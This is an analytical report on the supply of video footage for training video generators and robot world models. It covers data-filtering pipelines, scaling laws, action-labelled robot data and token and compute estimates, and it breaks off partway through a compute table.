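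The number of videos on YouTube grows by about 25 per cent a year, faster than the total hours of footage, because over 90 per cent of new uploads are Shorts, the site's short-form videos. Dividing the hours uploaded by the number of uploads gives an average of just over two minutes for a new video, compared with five minutes for all videos on the site. A forecast based on the number of videos would therefore overstate how quickly footage accumulates.

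Villalobos and colleagues used YouTube to estimate how much video exists across all platforms. They assumed YouTube held ten years of uploads at the current rate, or about 2.8 billion hours, which is close to Omdia's later figure. They then divided by YouTube's 7 per cent share of internet traffic to get about 40 billion hours. The estimate accounts for Chinese platforms only through that division. But a site's share of traffic reflects how much people use it, and a site with little footage can have many visitors, so 40 billion hours is little more than a guess.

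They mainly wanted to know whether video could relieve a shortage of text. They valued a second of video at 30 text tokens and estimated that all video amounts to about one quadrillion tokens, similar to the stock of text on the web. (They give 100 trillion tokens for YouTube, but their assumptions multiply to 300 trillion.) They concluded that video would not postpone the text limit by much. This conversion measures what video might teach a language model, so it cannot show when a video generator would run out of training data.

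People could also film far more than they do. Manufacturers produced about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if all those sensors recorded for a year, they would capture about a thousand times the video then on the web.

### From raw video to training clips

*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes how NVIDIA prepared the data for Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video world model for robots and vehicles. NVIDIA started with over 200 million videos from its own collections and open internet platforms. The videos totalled 35 million hours, equivalent to about 1.4 per cent of YouTube.

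Software first cut each video wherever the shot changed, because a model trained on clips that jump between scenes would learn false motion. It then cropped black borders and discarded clips shorter than 5 seconds. More than 6 billion clips remained, each at most 60 seconds long.

Five filters then checked the clips for low aesthetic quality, too much or too little motion, excessive overlaid text, technical distortion, and editing faults such as a video playing inside another video. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, ran last because it needs the most compute, and it checked for problems the other filters had missed. A classifier also sorted the clips by type so that the team could exclude video games, animation and cartoons, which don't follow real physics.

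A captioning model described each five-second window at three levels of detail. To remove duplicates, the pipeline grouped clips with similar content, compared the pairs within each group and kept the highest-resolution version.

About 4 per cent of the clips passed every stage, leaving roughly 200 million. The 6 billion clips came from 35 million hours of video, so they average at most 21 seconds each. If the surviving clips are of average length, the training set holds at most about 1.2 million hours.

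*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes NVIDIA's previous pipeline, which had the same main steps of splitting, filtering, captioning and removing duplicates. It started from 20 million hours of video and kept 30 per cent of its clips. NVIDIA attributes the fall from 30 to 4 per cent to stricter filtering. The share of clips kept therefore depends partly on how selective a developer can be.

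### Five stages of selection in LingBot-Video

To select training data for LingBot-Video, their mixture-of-experts model for robotics, Ma and colleagues scored every sample once for attributes such as resolution, motion, clarity and watermarks. As training progressed, they changed the rules for which samples to include.

1. The first stage used only images, at a height of 192 pixels, and removed those of the lowest quality.
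2. The second added video at the same resolution. To exclude clips that barely moved, the team combined a vision-language model's judgement with software that tracks points from frame to frame. This stage also brought in over 70,000 hours of robot, navigation and first-person footage, some of it simulated.
3. The third raised the resolution to 480 pixels and tightened the requirements for appearance and motion, which cut the amount of eligible video substantially.
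4. The fourth kept that resolution but treated sources differently. General video had to meet strict standards, while scarce footage of manipulation, navigation and first-person activity went through only minimal filtering.
5. The last used well under 1 per cent of the initial video pool, at 1080 pixels, to train a separate network that sharpens the main model's output.

The amount of usable footage depends on the stage of training. A blurry clip can help a model learn how objects move at low resolution but can't teach it fine detail, so high-resolution training could run short of footage while low-resolution training still has plenty. In the fourth stage, developers also relaxed their standards where footage was scarce. Ma and colleagues do not report how many hours of general video they started with, so their percentages cannot be converted into a total.

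### How much might survive

For its world model, *PAN* (2025) filtered video clips by motion, visual quality, overlaid text and unsuitable content, and kept 16.1 per cent of them. This left 8 million captioned clips but only about 4,500 hours of video, because the clips average two seconds. Datasets with similar numbers of clips can therefore differ greatly in running time.

The largest open collection gives a better estimate of how much video a developer without its own platform could obtain. In *LAION-BVD*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found links to 1.3 billion videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of them and got 80 million, totaling 13.5 million hours. The largest earlier dataset in their comparison, InternVid, has about 760,000 hours.

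| Model or dataset | Starting material | Material after selection | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 35 million hours, over 6 billion clips | About 200 million clips, at most about 1.2 million hours | About 4% of clips |
| First Cosmos model | 20 million hours | – | 30% of clips |
| *PAN* | – | 8 million clips, about 4,500 hours | 16.1% of clips |
| LingBot-Video, last stage | – | 1080-pixel clips for the sharpening network | Well under 1% of the video pool |
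| LAION-BVD, captioned part | 2.4 million videos, roughly 400,000 hours | 55 million clips, 168,000 hours | Roughly 40% of hours |

Hochlehnert and colleagues only lightly filtered the captioned part of their collection. They excluded very short and very long videos, cut the rest into scenes and removed static clips. The starting figure of 400,000 hours is based on the assumption that their random sample of 2.4 million videos had the same average length as the full collection.

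If 4 to 16 per cent of YouTube's 2.45 billion hours passed similar filters, 100 to 400 million hours would be usable. If the 1.3 billion linked videos were as long and as easy to download as those that Hochlehnert and colleagues tried, they would supply about 130 million hours, of which 5 to 21 million would pass the filters. The lower range is more realistic for most developers, because only Google, which owns YouTube, has direct access to the whole platform.

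Both ranges are probably too high for strict filters and too low for lenient ones. NVIDIA gathered footage for its own purposes, so a random YouTube video may well be less suitable. For example, music is the second-largest category in LAION-BVD, at 13 per cent of videos, and a song over a still picture would fail any motion filter. But using the first Cosmos model's 30 per cent would roughly double the upper figures.

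It is also unclear how much strict filtering helps. Hochlehnert and colleagues trained a model to match videos with text, once on 10 million of their lightly filtered clips and once on an equally large, heavily filtered subset of InternVid. The model averaged 61.3 on recognition and search tests when trained on the lightly filtered clips, and 58.0 when trained on the InternVid subset. The gap narrowed to 2.1 points when the team averaged each trained model's weights with its starting weights.

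This is limited evidence for relaxing the filters on a video generator's training data. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that they did not test generative models. A model that matches videos with text can ignore a watermark or a shaky camera, but a generator may learn to reproduce them. The two datasets also had different captions, which could explain part of the gap.

### Why hours overstate information

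An hour of video contains about 90,000 frames at 25 frames per second, but most frames differ little from the one before. The Wan autoencoder can merge four frames into one time slot and still reconstruct the clip. Villalobos and colleagues treated each second of video as equivalent to one independent image, and thought this might be an overestimate. They suggest that most of the useful information may be in the speech, which would amount to only four or five text tokens per second.

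Separate clips also repeat each other, because people film the same kinds of scene and upload copies and excerpts of existing videos. A test by Hochlehnert and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much extra variety helps. They trained their model on 50 million samples, drawn either from 10 million different clips, each used about five times, or from 50 million different clips. The larger set raised the average score only from 61.4 to 62.0. Most of the extra clips added little in this setting, although benchmarks of common actions would barely reflect better coverage of rare ones.

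The driving model likewise lost little when its pool of footage shrank to 55 hours, but learning rare events requires far more. Suppose one kind of near-collision happens once every 1,000 hours of driving. A collection of 5,500 hours would contain five or six examples, and one of 55 hours would have a 95 per cent chance of containing none. A developer who wanted 1,000 examples would need about a million hours, almost all of it ordinary road that the model had already learned. New footage can therefore stop improving average loss long before the collection contains enough rare events.

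Developers respond by selecting for variety. Ma and colleagues organised their samples into 50,000 narrow concepts, grouped under 25 broad ones, and sorted videos into several hundred types of action. Later in training, they raised the share of rare or difficult concepts and lowered that of common ones. They judged difficulty partly by the model's loss on each concept, and chose what footage to acquire next based on gaps in coverage. Rebalancing makes better use of rare clips but also repeats them more often, so repetition stops helping sooner for these clips than for common ones.

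Adding up the hours in published datasets would count much of the same footage several times. In the comparison by Hochlehnert and colleagues, four collections of 3,000 to 172,000 hours, including Panda-70M and Koala-36M, all draw on the 371,500 hours of HD-VILA-100M, and a fifth draws partly on Panda-70M. Together they add new clip boundaries and captions but hardly any new video.

### Who can obtain the footage

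Google has the best access to online video because it owns YouTube. An Omdia analyst quoted by Cyprus Mail says the platform's content "forms the backbone of Google's video training data for Gemini". Most of that content has few viewers, and Omdia found that the most-watched 1 per cent of videos account for 91 per cent of viewing time. Obscure videos can still show useful everyday scenes, so low viewing figures alone are no reason to exclude them.

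Other developers have to license video, film it or download it from platforms that increasingly obstruct downloading. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube now slows or blocks automated requests more readily, which they attribute partly to companies collecting training data for commercial AI. YouTube has also changed how it delivers video, which has repeatedly broken yt-dlp, a widely used download program. These obstacles also affect small-scale research.

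Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same program for their 80 million downloads, with 2,000 virtual servers and a network that routed requests through residential internet connections. They think that because billions of videos are publicly available, the main bottleneck for large video datasets is the compute, storage and engineering needed to download and process them. A well-funded developer could therefore overcome part of the apparent data limit by spending more. Their newest videos date from early 2024, however, and repeating the effort could be harder now that YouTube has tightened its controls.

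Permission is a separate problem from technical access. Hochlehnert and colleagues publish their links and captioned subsets, but give the raw videos only to research institutions that accept their terms. Zheng and colleagues found that many uploaders seem to be addressing friends or family, even though anyone can watch. The supply of video that a commercial developer can legally use could therefore be much smaller than the supply of public video.

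### Generated and simulated footage

AI systems now produce almost as many videos a year as people upload to YouTube. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimate the AI total for 2026 at between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos. They collected the public feed of OpenAI's Sora for 54 days, tracked a counter on the website of the video company HeyGen for 90 days, and added figures from six other providers. Grok Imagine alone accounts for about 3.8 billion of the videos.

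If generated videos averaged ten seconds, the central estimate of 7.2 billion would come to about 20 million hours, or 8 per cent of the hours people upload to YouTube in a year. That share could grow quickly. In the scenario that Coignion and colleagues consider a lower bound on demand, the number of videos generated each year rises almost thirteenfold by 2030, and the videos get longer.

Training on these generated videos would let developers use compute to produce more data. Coignion and colleagues put the processor energy at about 24 watt-hours per video, so a million hours of ten-second videos would take nearly 9 gigawatt-hours. A developer with spare compute and too little footage might find that worthwhile. But a generator's output is based on its own training data, so it may add little information about the world beyond what that data already contained.

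Developers seem to be concerned about AI-generated video in their training data. Ma and colleagues used a detector to find samples that were probably AI-generated and gave them less weight in training. In a later stage, they paired real videos with generated ones and trained the model to prefer the real ones. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* describes filters that exclude synthetic patterns, games and animation from general pretraining.

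Simulators can add information that a video generator lacks, because programmers build the rules of motion and collision into them. They can also stage rare events on demand. Ma and colleagues included simulated robots in their pretraining data. *Cosmos 3* (2026), on NVIDIA's later model, describes pretraining on a large general collection, then adding targeted synthetic data to improve particular abilities.

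These choices suggest that synthetic footage is more useful for filling specific gaps than for replacing real video in bulk. The evidence is weak because none of these projects reports training the same model with and without synthetic footage at equal compute. Such a comparison would have to test the model on real video, since a model trained on generated clips could learn the generator's mistakes and still do well on similar clips.

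### Driving, where footage is scarce

The 5,500 hours that Besnier and colleagues used took about seven months to record, from June to December 2025, in 28 countries. YouTube receives that much video in 11 minutes. The team set aside whole trips for validation and testing, which left 260,853 videos of about a minute each, or roughly 4,350 hours, for training. Besnier and colleagues still had about three times as much driving footage as was used for two earlier models, VISTA and GEM, which relied on public data. The supplier, NATIX, plans to release at least 2,000 hours publicly but has so far released only 100.

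Companies with their own vehicles can gather more. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA assembled about 3.1 million 20-second clips from its driving platform, or about 17,200 hours of driving. Seven cameras recorded each clip, so counting each camera separately gives about 120,000 hours. The extra views show more of each scene but no additional journeys or accidents, so 17,200 hours is the better guide to how many rare events the dataset contains.

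NVIDIA selected these clips from a larger collection to cover a planned range of conditions, including snow, fog, tunnels and sharp turns. Its 17,200 hours are therefore probably more varied than the same amount of uninterrupted driving. Still, finding 1,000 examples of an event that happens once in 1,000 hours would take a million hours, nearly 60 times as much video.

Ordinary drivers may have uploaded far more video than any of these companies have collected. If one hour in a thousand on YouTube showed the view from a moving car, that would be about 2.5 million hours. But the cameras would differ in position and quality, and many videos would show recognisable faces and licence plates. The NATIX footage is blurred to protect privacy, so a model cannot learn from it where a pedestrian is looking.

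A developer can also combine general video with fleet footage. NVIDIA's general pretraining data already included driving videos, and the team added recordings from its own fleet. A model can learn how objects move and how scenes look from general video, and learn what is specific to driving from the scarce fleet footage. Besnier and colleagues trained only on driving footage, so their results do not show how much of it a model would still need if it also trained on general video.

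## World models that learn from actions

Training a simulator that an agent can steer requires footage paired with recorded actions, which is scarce outside video games. Robots have produced perhaps 300,000 hours of it, while people have uploaded billions of hours of ordinary video. Data will therefore probably limit robot models well before it limits general video generators. But in the largest scaling study of robot world models, changing the training method lowered the apparent error floor without any new footage, so part of the apparent data shortage has another cause.

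### Why steering needs recorded actions

Suppose a camera shows a robot's gripper above a cup. Plain footage teaches a model what usually happens next. With s for the scene so far, a for an action and s′ for what follows, that is

p(s′ | s) = Σ_a p(a | s)·p(s′ | s, a)

A planner needs to predict the outcome of one particular action, but footage without recorded actions shows only the outcomes combined across possible actions. If the robot's operators nearly always made it grasp the cup, the model may predict a grasp whatever command it receives.

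Recording the actions helps only with actions that somebody took. According to *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), the main limit on a world model is the range of action consequences in its data, not the number of recordings. Its method directs a robot to try actions whose effects should be predictable but which the existing data do not explain. In robotic environments, this was up to 85 times as data-efficient as passively collecting expert demonstrations. However, the method needs a simpler implementation before anyone can use it at pretraining scale.

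Most robot recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while software logs data from its joints and cameras. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. In *Robotics has a scaling law*, Li cites an estimate by the investment firm Bessemer that the world has about 300,000 hours of usable manipulation data. YouTube holds about 8,000 times as much video. The 23 public datasets that Zholus and colleagues combined for RoboJEPA contain 6,692 hours of recorded action, about 2 per cent of Bessemer's figure.

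These hours are also less interchangeable than hours of web video. Two collections, AgiBot World and Open X-Embodiment, supply 81 per cent of the total, and 482 hours come from a simulator. A single robot arm typically needs seven numbers per step to describe its motion, while one of the humanoids needs 25. RoboJEPA has a separate input layer for each of 26 action formats. Some recordings have only one frame per second, so an hour of them shows much less motion than an hour of ordinary video.

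### Scaling laws from game logs

Games are the exception to the shortage, because software can log every button press. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024), Pearce, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft trained autoregressive models on 8.6 years (about 75,000 hours) of human play from the team combat game Bleeding Edge. The models predicted the next frame from earlier frames and controller inputs, and their loss fell with compute along power laws like those for text.

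The best split between model size and data depended on the tokenizer, the network that turns each frame into codebook entries. It also differed between models trained to predict the next frame and models trained to predict the player's actions.

| What the model predicts | Input per frame | Size exponent | Data exponent | Data for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 | 34 times |
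| Frames | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 | 13 times |
| Actions | 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 | 110 times |
| Actions | One continuous vector | 0.66 | 0.34 | 10 times |

With 540 tokens per frame, predicting actions takes far more data than predicting frames. Pearce and colleagues trace this to the loss, which covers only the 16 action tokens out of the 556 that make up a frame and its action. The model therefore gets feedback on about 3 per cent of what it reads. That feedback is also vague, because a player may push the stick forward either to chase an enemy or to escape one. The researchers reproduced both effects in tiny text models. The size exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.50 when they scored only the last of 16 characters, and to 0.15 when the model had to predict only which of two classes that last character belonged to.

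The tokenizer comparison is less controlled, because the 540-token models were trained on seven game maps and the 256-token models were trained on one. A second experiment, on 14 days of robot-arm recordings, changed only the tokenizer. The size exponent rose from 0.56 with 16 tokens per frame to 0.65 with 256, which supports the same conclusion, though all of those models had fewer than a million parameters.

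The fitting method matters about as much. For the third row of the table, Pearce and colleagues fitted the loss formula directly, because the larger action-predicting models had not levelled off. For the other rows, they used the best model at each compute budget. Using the loss formula there too would have changed the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.22 in the second row and from 0.34 to 0.53 in the last.

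Pearce and colleagues tested the 256-token law by training an 894-million-parameter model with ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the law. The model's size and token count matched the predicted optimum at the point where its loss came closest to the predicted curve. The loss did not quite reach the curve, and the researchers suspect that they had not tuned the model enough. They kept their runs within about four passes over the data, a range in which repetition does little harm when training on text. Their laws describe how the demand for action-labelled footage grows but do not cover what happens once it runs out.

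### RoboJEPA and the choice of curve

Zholus and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did the corresponding study for robots in October 2026. They trained RoboJEPA at eight sizes from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, with between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. They tested each model by giving it one moment of a recording and the actions that followed, and having it predict the next nine steps from its own earlier predictions. They measured error as in training, but on new scenes from DROID, a dataset of a real Franka arm, and RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens.

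The lowest error at each level of compute forms a frontier. Zholus and colleagues fitted four kinds of curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then checked how well each predicted the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The ordinary power law is L = E + A·C^α, with α negative. The second-order law lets the exponent itself change with compute:

L = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

The other two scaling laws come from earlier work. A broken neural scaling law joins two power-law segments with a smooth bend, and a unified neural scaling law treats model size and data as separate inputs.

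| Curve | Floor E on DROID | Floor E on RoboCasa | Prediction error on DROID | Prediction error on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.182 | 0.075 | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order law | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken law | About 0.2 | About 0.17 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law | 0.098 | 0.046 | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law made the best predictions for the larger models. On DROID, its local exponent steepens from about −0.22 at 10²⁰ FLOP to −0.53 at the top of the range, so the error approaches its floor faster as compute grows, but the floor is higher. The formula describes little beyond the measured range. Below about 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, the same constants would make the error rise with compute.

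The power law and the second-order law give similar DROID errors for the largest run, 0.219 and 0.223 at 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, but they diverge at larger scales. More compute could lower the error by another 0.037 under the power law, but by only about 0.005 under the second-order law. The gap is wider in the simulated kitchens, where the remaining reductions are about 0.100 and 0.012, respectively.

Zholus and colleagues conclude that RoboJEPA is close to saturation under its current training and data budget, because the two curves that predicted best have similar floors. The evidence favours their conclusion, but the test only included models up to four times as large as the biggest ones in the fit, and a curve can predict well over such a short range and still have the wrong floor. The unified law has a DROID floor less than half as high as those of the two best curves, but it still predicted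 the larger DROID models better than the power law did. However, it had the advantage of using each model's size and data separately.

*RoboJEPA* attributes the saturation to multiple epochs over a fixed corpus in its conclusion, but describes the runs as single-epoch in an appendix. The published settings point to multiple epochs. Each training step used 768 single-camera clips of 16 frames, and the largest model trained for 300,000 steps before the final stage. At five frames per second, that comes to about 205,000 hours of video, or nearly 14 passes over the 15,022-hour corpus. Frame rates differ between datasets, so some recordings were repeated more often than others. R* is unknown for robot video, so 14 passes could be worth about ten times the corpus in fresh data, as for text, or only twice the corpus, as for still images.

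### What the robots could do

To plan with RoboJEPA, a program encodes a picture of the goal, has the model predict the results of many candidate action sequences, and picks the sequence whose predicted features come closest to the goal's. In the simulated kitchens, abilities appeared at different levels of training compute:

- Moving the gripper to a target position began to work at about 10²⁰ FLOP.
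- Doing so while holding an object took about 3 × 10²⁰.
- Getting round an obstacle began to work at about 10²¹ and stopped improving at about 10²².
- No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²² FLOP.

Average error doesn't show this progression. Pushing first works at 10²² FLOP, where the second-order law for DROID predicts an error of 0.234, only 0.016 above its floor. Object contact takes up little of most recordings, so a model whose average error is close to its floor can still gain something important from more compute.

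Success also rose with model size on a real robot arm. The 8-billion-parameter model grasped an object in 67 per cent of attempts, lifted it in 50 per cent, and picked it up and placed it elsewhere in 27 per cent. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 60, 30 and 21 per cent.

The results for obstacles and pushing depended on a change in training. Zholus and colleagues first trained the models to predict only two steps ahead from their own output. Smaller models then often beat larger ones on the obstacle task, and a 300-million-parameter model did better than one with a billion parameters. The researchers repeated only the final stage of training from the saved models, using ten-step predictions, and higher-resolution images on half of the processors. After that, obstacle avoidance improved steadily with compute.

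This longer-prediction recipe uses about 3.3 times as much compute per step at 8 billion parameters, but the final stage is short. Above a total of roughly 10²¹ FLOP, it gave a lower error for the same compute, and the fitted floor fell on both DROID and RoboCasa, even though the team had added no footage. They changed the prediction length and the resolution together, so it isn't clear which of them lowered the floor, but the data alone cannot have set the first floor.

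An earlier problem in the same project supports the same conclusion. Zholus and colleagues began with the V-JEPA 2 encoder and found that predictors above a certain size often collapsed and that adding data often made training unstable. Both problems went away with V-JEPA 2.1, an encoder whose features capture the layout of a scene much better. In published tests, its depth estimation error is 0.307, compared with 0.642 for V-JEPA 2.

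### Many hours of video, few of action

The most direct way around the shortage is to learn how the world looks and moves from plain video, and to use recorded actions only for control. Meta trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained an action-conditioned predictor on data from a robot arm, which Li puts at 62 hours and Zholus and colleagues put at about 26. Li reports that the robot could then pick up and put down unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

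RoboJEPA used at least a hundred times as many hours of action data as V-JEPA 2 and succeeded 27 per cent of the time on its own pick-and-place task. This doesn't show that the extra data was useless, because RoboJEPA had only a picture of the final state to guide it, and Zholus and colleagues warn that the two methods are not directly comparable. V-JEPA 2 shows that a few dozen hours can be enough for simple tasks, but one result is not enough to determine when more hours stop helping.

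*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) tests how many action labels a world model needs. It describes Dreamer 4, a model with 2 billion parameters that trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft play. The researchers used all the video every time but varied how many hours included the player's actions. They then scored how closely generated frames matched real ones, on a scale where a model trained without actions scores 0 and one trained with all of them scores 100. With ten hours of actions, the model scored 53 on one measure of image similarity and 75 on another. With a hundred hours, it scored 85 and 100. The gain from action labels therefore levels off once about 4 per cent of the footage has them.

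They also trained a model that received actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape. Its video of the Nether and the End, two very different settings, was unlabelled. The model still scored 76 and 80 in those settings. When the training data included no video of the Nether, the model generated it poorly. So the model could apply what it had learned about the controls to another setting, but it needed to have seen video of that setting. This is easier than transferring between robots with different bodies, because Minecraft's controls are the same everywhere.

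### Actions inferred from video

Developers can also estimate the missing actions. A latent action model has two parts. An inverse model compares one moment with the next and infers a short code z for what changed, and a forward model predicts the next moment from the past and that code:

z_t = g(s_t, s_(t+1)), with loss ‖s_(t+1) − p(s_0, …, s_t, z_t)‖₁

The code has to be limited, or it could simply contain the whole next frame. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues at Meta (2026) tried three limits on ordinary web video: adding noise to the code, penalising codes that used many values, and restricting the code to a small codebook. The codebook was too coarse to describe events such as a person walking into a room. They also spliced unrelated videos together and found that prediction error at least doubled at the cuts, which means the codes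 did not contain whole frames.

Garrido and colleagues then trained a small network on labelled recordings to translate a robot's real commands into these codes. The world model itself had never trained on those recordings. It planned arm movements about as well as V-JEPA 2's action-conditioned predictor, but not as well as the best specialised model.

More web video improved the model's predictions of web video but had no significant effect on planning for the robot arm. Longer training helped planning most clearly. The standard run used only about 1 per cent of the available frames, so compute was more likely to be the limit than footage. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that the planning test may also have been too easy to show a benefit from more varied video.

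In *OpenNWM* (2026), training a navigation model on four times as much unlabelled video lowered its error on a measure of visual similarity by a modest 6 per cent. The gains had not yet levelled off, as the last quarter of the video still helped. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) reports that using inferred actions cut about tenfold the number of labelled samples needed in simulated control tasks.

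An agent trained on a small amount of video with logged actions can outperform one trained on far more video with inferred actions. VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube play, with key presses and mouse movements estimated by a network. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that a modern imitation agent did better using only the relevant part of the 2,541 logged hours. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth of VPT's data and obtained diamonds, a long task that VPT could not complete under the same conditions. The newer agents also had better architectures and training, so the comparison is stronger evidence that those matter than it is about the quality of the inferred labels.

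### First-person human video

Video from a head-mounted camera shows hands at work from roughly a robot's viewpoint, and recording it doesn't require a robot. Developers either track the hands and treat their motion as the action, or infer a latent action. *DreamDojo* (2026) used latent actions to pretrain a robot world model on 44,000 hours of such video before a short training stage on the target robot.

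Several teams have varied the amount of data while keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. *HumanScale* (2026), *Motus2* (2026) and the NVIDIA-led *EgoScale* (2026) varied the amount of human video, as did Dyna Robotics (2026) with its model DYNA-2. *UniWAM* (2026) and *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) varied the hours of robot recordings.

| Study | Data | Range in hours | Result |
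|---|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | Human video with hand motion | Up to 20,854 | Loss fell by a constant amount per doubling |
| *HumanScale* | Human video | 100 to 5,000 | The same, still falling at 5,000 hours |
| *Motus2* | Human video from two lenses | 2,000 to 20,000 | The same, with smaller sets levelling off earlier in training |
| Dyna Robotics | Human video | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Score on 14 robot tasks rose from 20 to 53 per cent |
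| *UniWAM* | Robot recordings | 250 to 5,000 | Task completion rose from 0.35 to 0.67 |
| *Elucidating the Design Space* | Robot recordings, fixed compute | 200 to 3,000 | Action error fell by a constant amount per doubling |

None of these gains had stopped at the top of the range tested, and several of the teams describe their results as unsaturated. Unsaturated results can still have diminishing returns. If loss follows a − b·ln(D), where D is hours of data, each doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same amount, so each extra hour helps less than the one before. An hour added to 5,000 hours lowers the loss about one fiftieth as much as an hour added to 100. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely, because the loss would eventually become negative.

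DYNA-2 covers by far the widest range of training data. Dyna Robotics says performance improved with every added hour of video, without reaching a plateau. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports scores of 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent at 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. Models trained on up to 100,000 hours never managed to turn a key in a lockbox, while the model trained on a million hours succeeded 90 per cent of the time. However, gmagazine gives the fitted error as proportional to D^(−0.018), where D is the amount of video, so ten times as much video lowers the error by only 4 per cent, and a thousand times as much by 12 per cent. The company ran these tests on its own model, and a jump on one task is weak evidence about the effect of another tenfold increase in video.

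Researchers have not settled how many hours of human video can replace an hour of robot data. In *HumanNet* (2026), a model that started from 1,000 hours of human video matched one that started from 100 hours of robot data. *HumanScale* found that human video could outperform the same number of hours of robot data, and attributes this to the greater variety of human footage. The two findings need not conflict, since *HumanNet* did not test a smaller amount of human video against its 100 hours of robot data. In *UniWAM*, adding an equal amount of human video helped only once there were 1,000 hours of robot data, perhaps because smaller datasets gave the model too little data to learn how human hands relate to robot grippers.

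These studies mostly measure how well a model chooses or predicts actions. A world model must also predict the scene, so the curves are only indirect evidence of how much footage a world model needs.

### Simulators and generated practice

Simulators record actions automatically, and a developer can run them for as long as compute allows. Neither Pearce and colleagues nor the Dreamer 4 team tested whether game logs help a model of a real robot, so the 75,000 hours from Bleeding Edge cannot simply be added to the robot total. The 482 simulated hours made up about 7 per cent of RoboJEPA's training samples, but Zholus and colleagues do not compare this mix with one that excludes them.

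A video model can also turn spare compute into training data for a robot's control policy. Li describes DreamGen, which started from one teleoperated demonstration, generated variations with new objects and rooms, and trained a humanoid on them. The robot learned 22 new behaviours, and its success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of generated clips. Generated clips are less useful for pretraining the world model, which could copy the generator's mistakes about contact and force.

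### Too little data or a flawed recipe

For robots, the evidence suggests that data is the tighter limit. The clearest evidence is from *λ₀* (2026), which trained the same 2-billion-parameter model for 100,000 updates on between 5 and 100 per cent of its human video. With less video, the loss on held-out recordings reached its lowest point earlier and then rose, so further compute made those models worse. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, training on 15 times as many hours of robot data lowered the error with no increase in compute.

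Neither experiment shows that extra data beats extra compute at the scale of the largest models. RoboJEPA is the only one of these studies to reach 8 billion parameters on robot recordings, and it varied compute but not the hours of recordings. Its error floor could come from the corpus, the frozen encoder or the training objective. The predictor also gives only one answer, so no amount of robot data would remove the error that arises when the recorded past and the action leave more than one outcome possible, for instance when a moving wrist camera reveals something that was out of view.

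The longer-prediction recipe shows that training accounted for some of the original floor, but not how much of the new floor is due to data. Zholus and colleagues could find out by training the same model sizes on a quarter, a half and all of the corpus under both recipes. If the floor fell as they added hours of recordings, data would be the limit. If it changed only with the recipe, collecting more of the same recordings would waste money.

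Action labels may not be the bottleneck, since Dreamer 4 needed them for only a small share of its footage and V-JEPA 2 needed them for a few dozen hours. Varied footage of things being touched, moved and dropped is harder to replace. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found in controlled comparisons that the diversity of human video improved robot policies independently of its duration. A developer with 6,692 hours of mostly similar tabletop recordings would probably gain more from footage of new objects, rooms and mistakes than from another 6,692 hours of similar recordings.

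## The training budget at which footage would run out

The largest robot model in the previous section trained on its recordings about 14 times, so robot developers already depend on reuse. General web video is much more plentiful. If the scaling law of Yin and colleagues holds far beyond the range they tested, the filtered web video that an outside company could download would be enough to train on without repetition until runs reach about 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 5 to 50 times the compute used to train Movie Gen, Meta's 2024 video generator. Repeating the video would raise this limit much further.

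### Tokens in an hour of video

Take video of 832 by 480 pixels at 16 frames per second, a format close to what developers call 480p. The Wan autoencoder compresses each side eightfold and time fourfold. ComfyUI Wiki's *Sand AI Releases MAGI-1* (2025) gives the same ratios for MAGI-1, an open video model from the Chinese company Sand AI. If the generator then merges the compressed grid into two-by-two patches, an hour of video becomes:

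- across: 832 / 8 / 2 = 52 tokens
- down: 480 / 8 / 2 = 30 tokens
- time slots per second: 16 / 4 = 4
- tokens per second: 52 × 30 × 4 = 6,240
- tokens per hour: 6,240 × 3,600 ≈ 22.5 million

At 1280 by 720 pixels (720p), the grid is 80 by 45, which gives 51.8 million tokens per hour of footage at 16 frames per second and 77.8 million at 24. An autoencoder that compressed each side sixteenfold would cut these figures to a quarter.

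In theory, an archive therefore lasts longer at higher resolution. But sharper footage shows the same events, so a model may not learn two or three times as much from it.

### Compute for an hour of video

The table uses Yin and colleagues' formula for compute per token, which includes attention: ¾·N·(7 + n/d), where N is the number of parameters, n is the number of tokens per clip and d is the model's width. It assumes a 14-billion-parameter model and clips of about five seconds. Yin and colleagues kept d at 128 times the number of layers, which gives a model of this size a width of about 4,830.

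| Format | Tokens per hour | Tokens per clip | Operations per token | FLOP per hour of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256, 16 frames per second | 3.7 million | 5,376 | 6.1N | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
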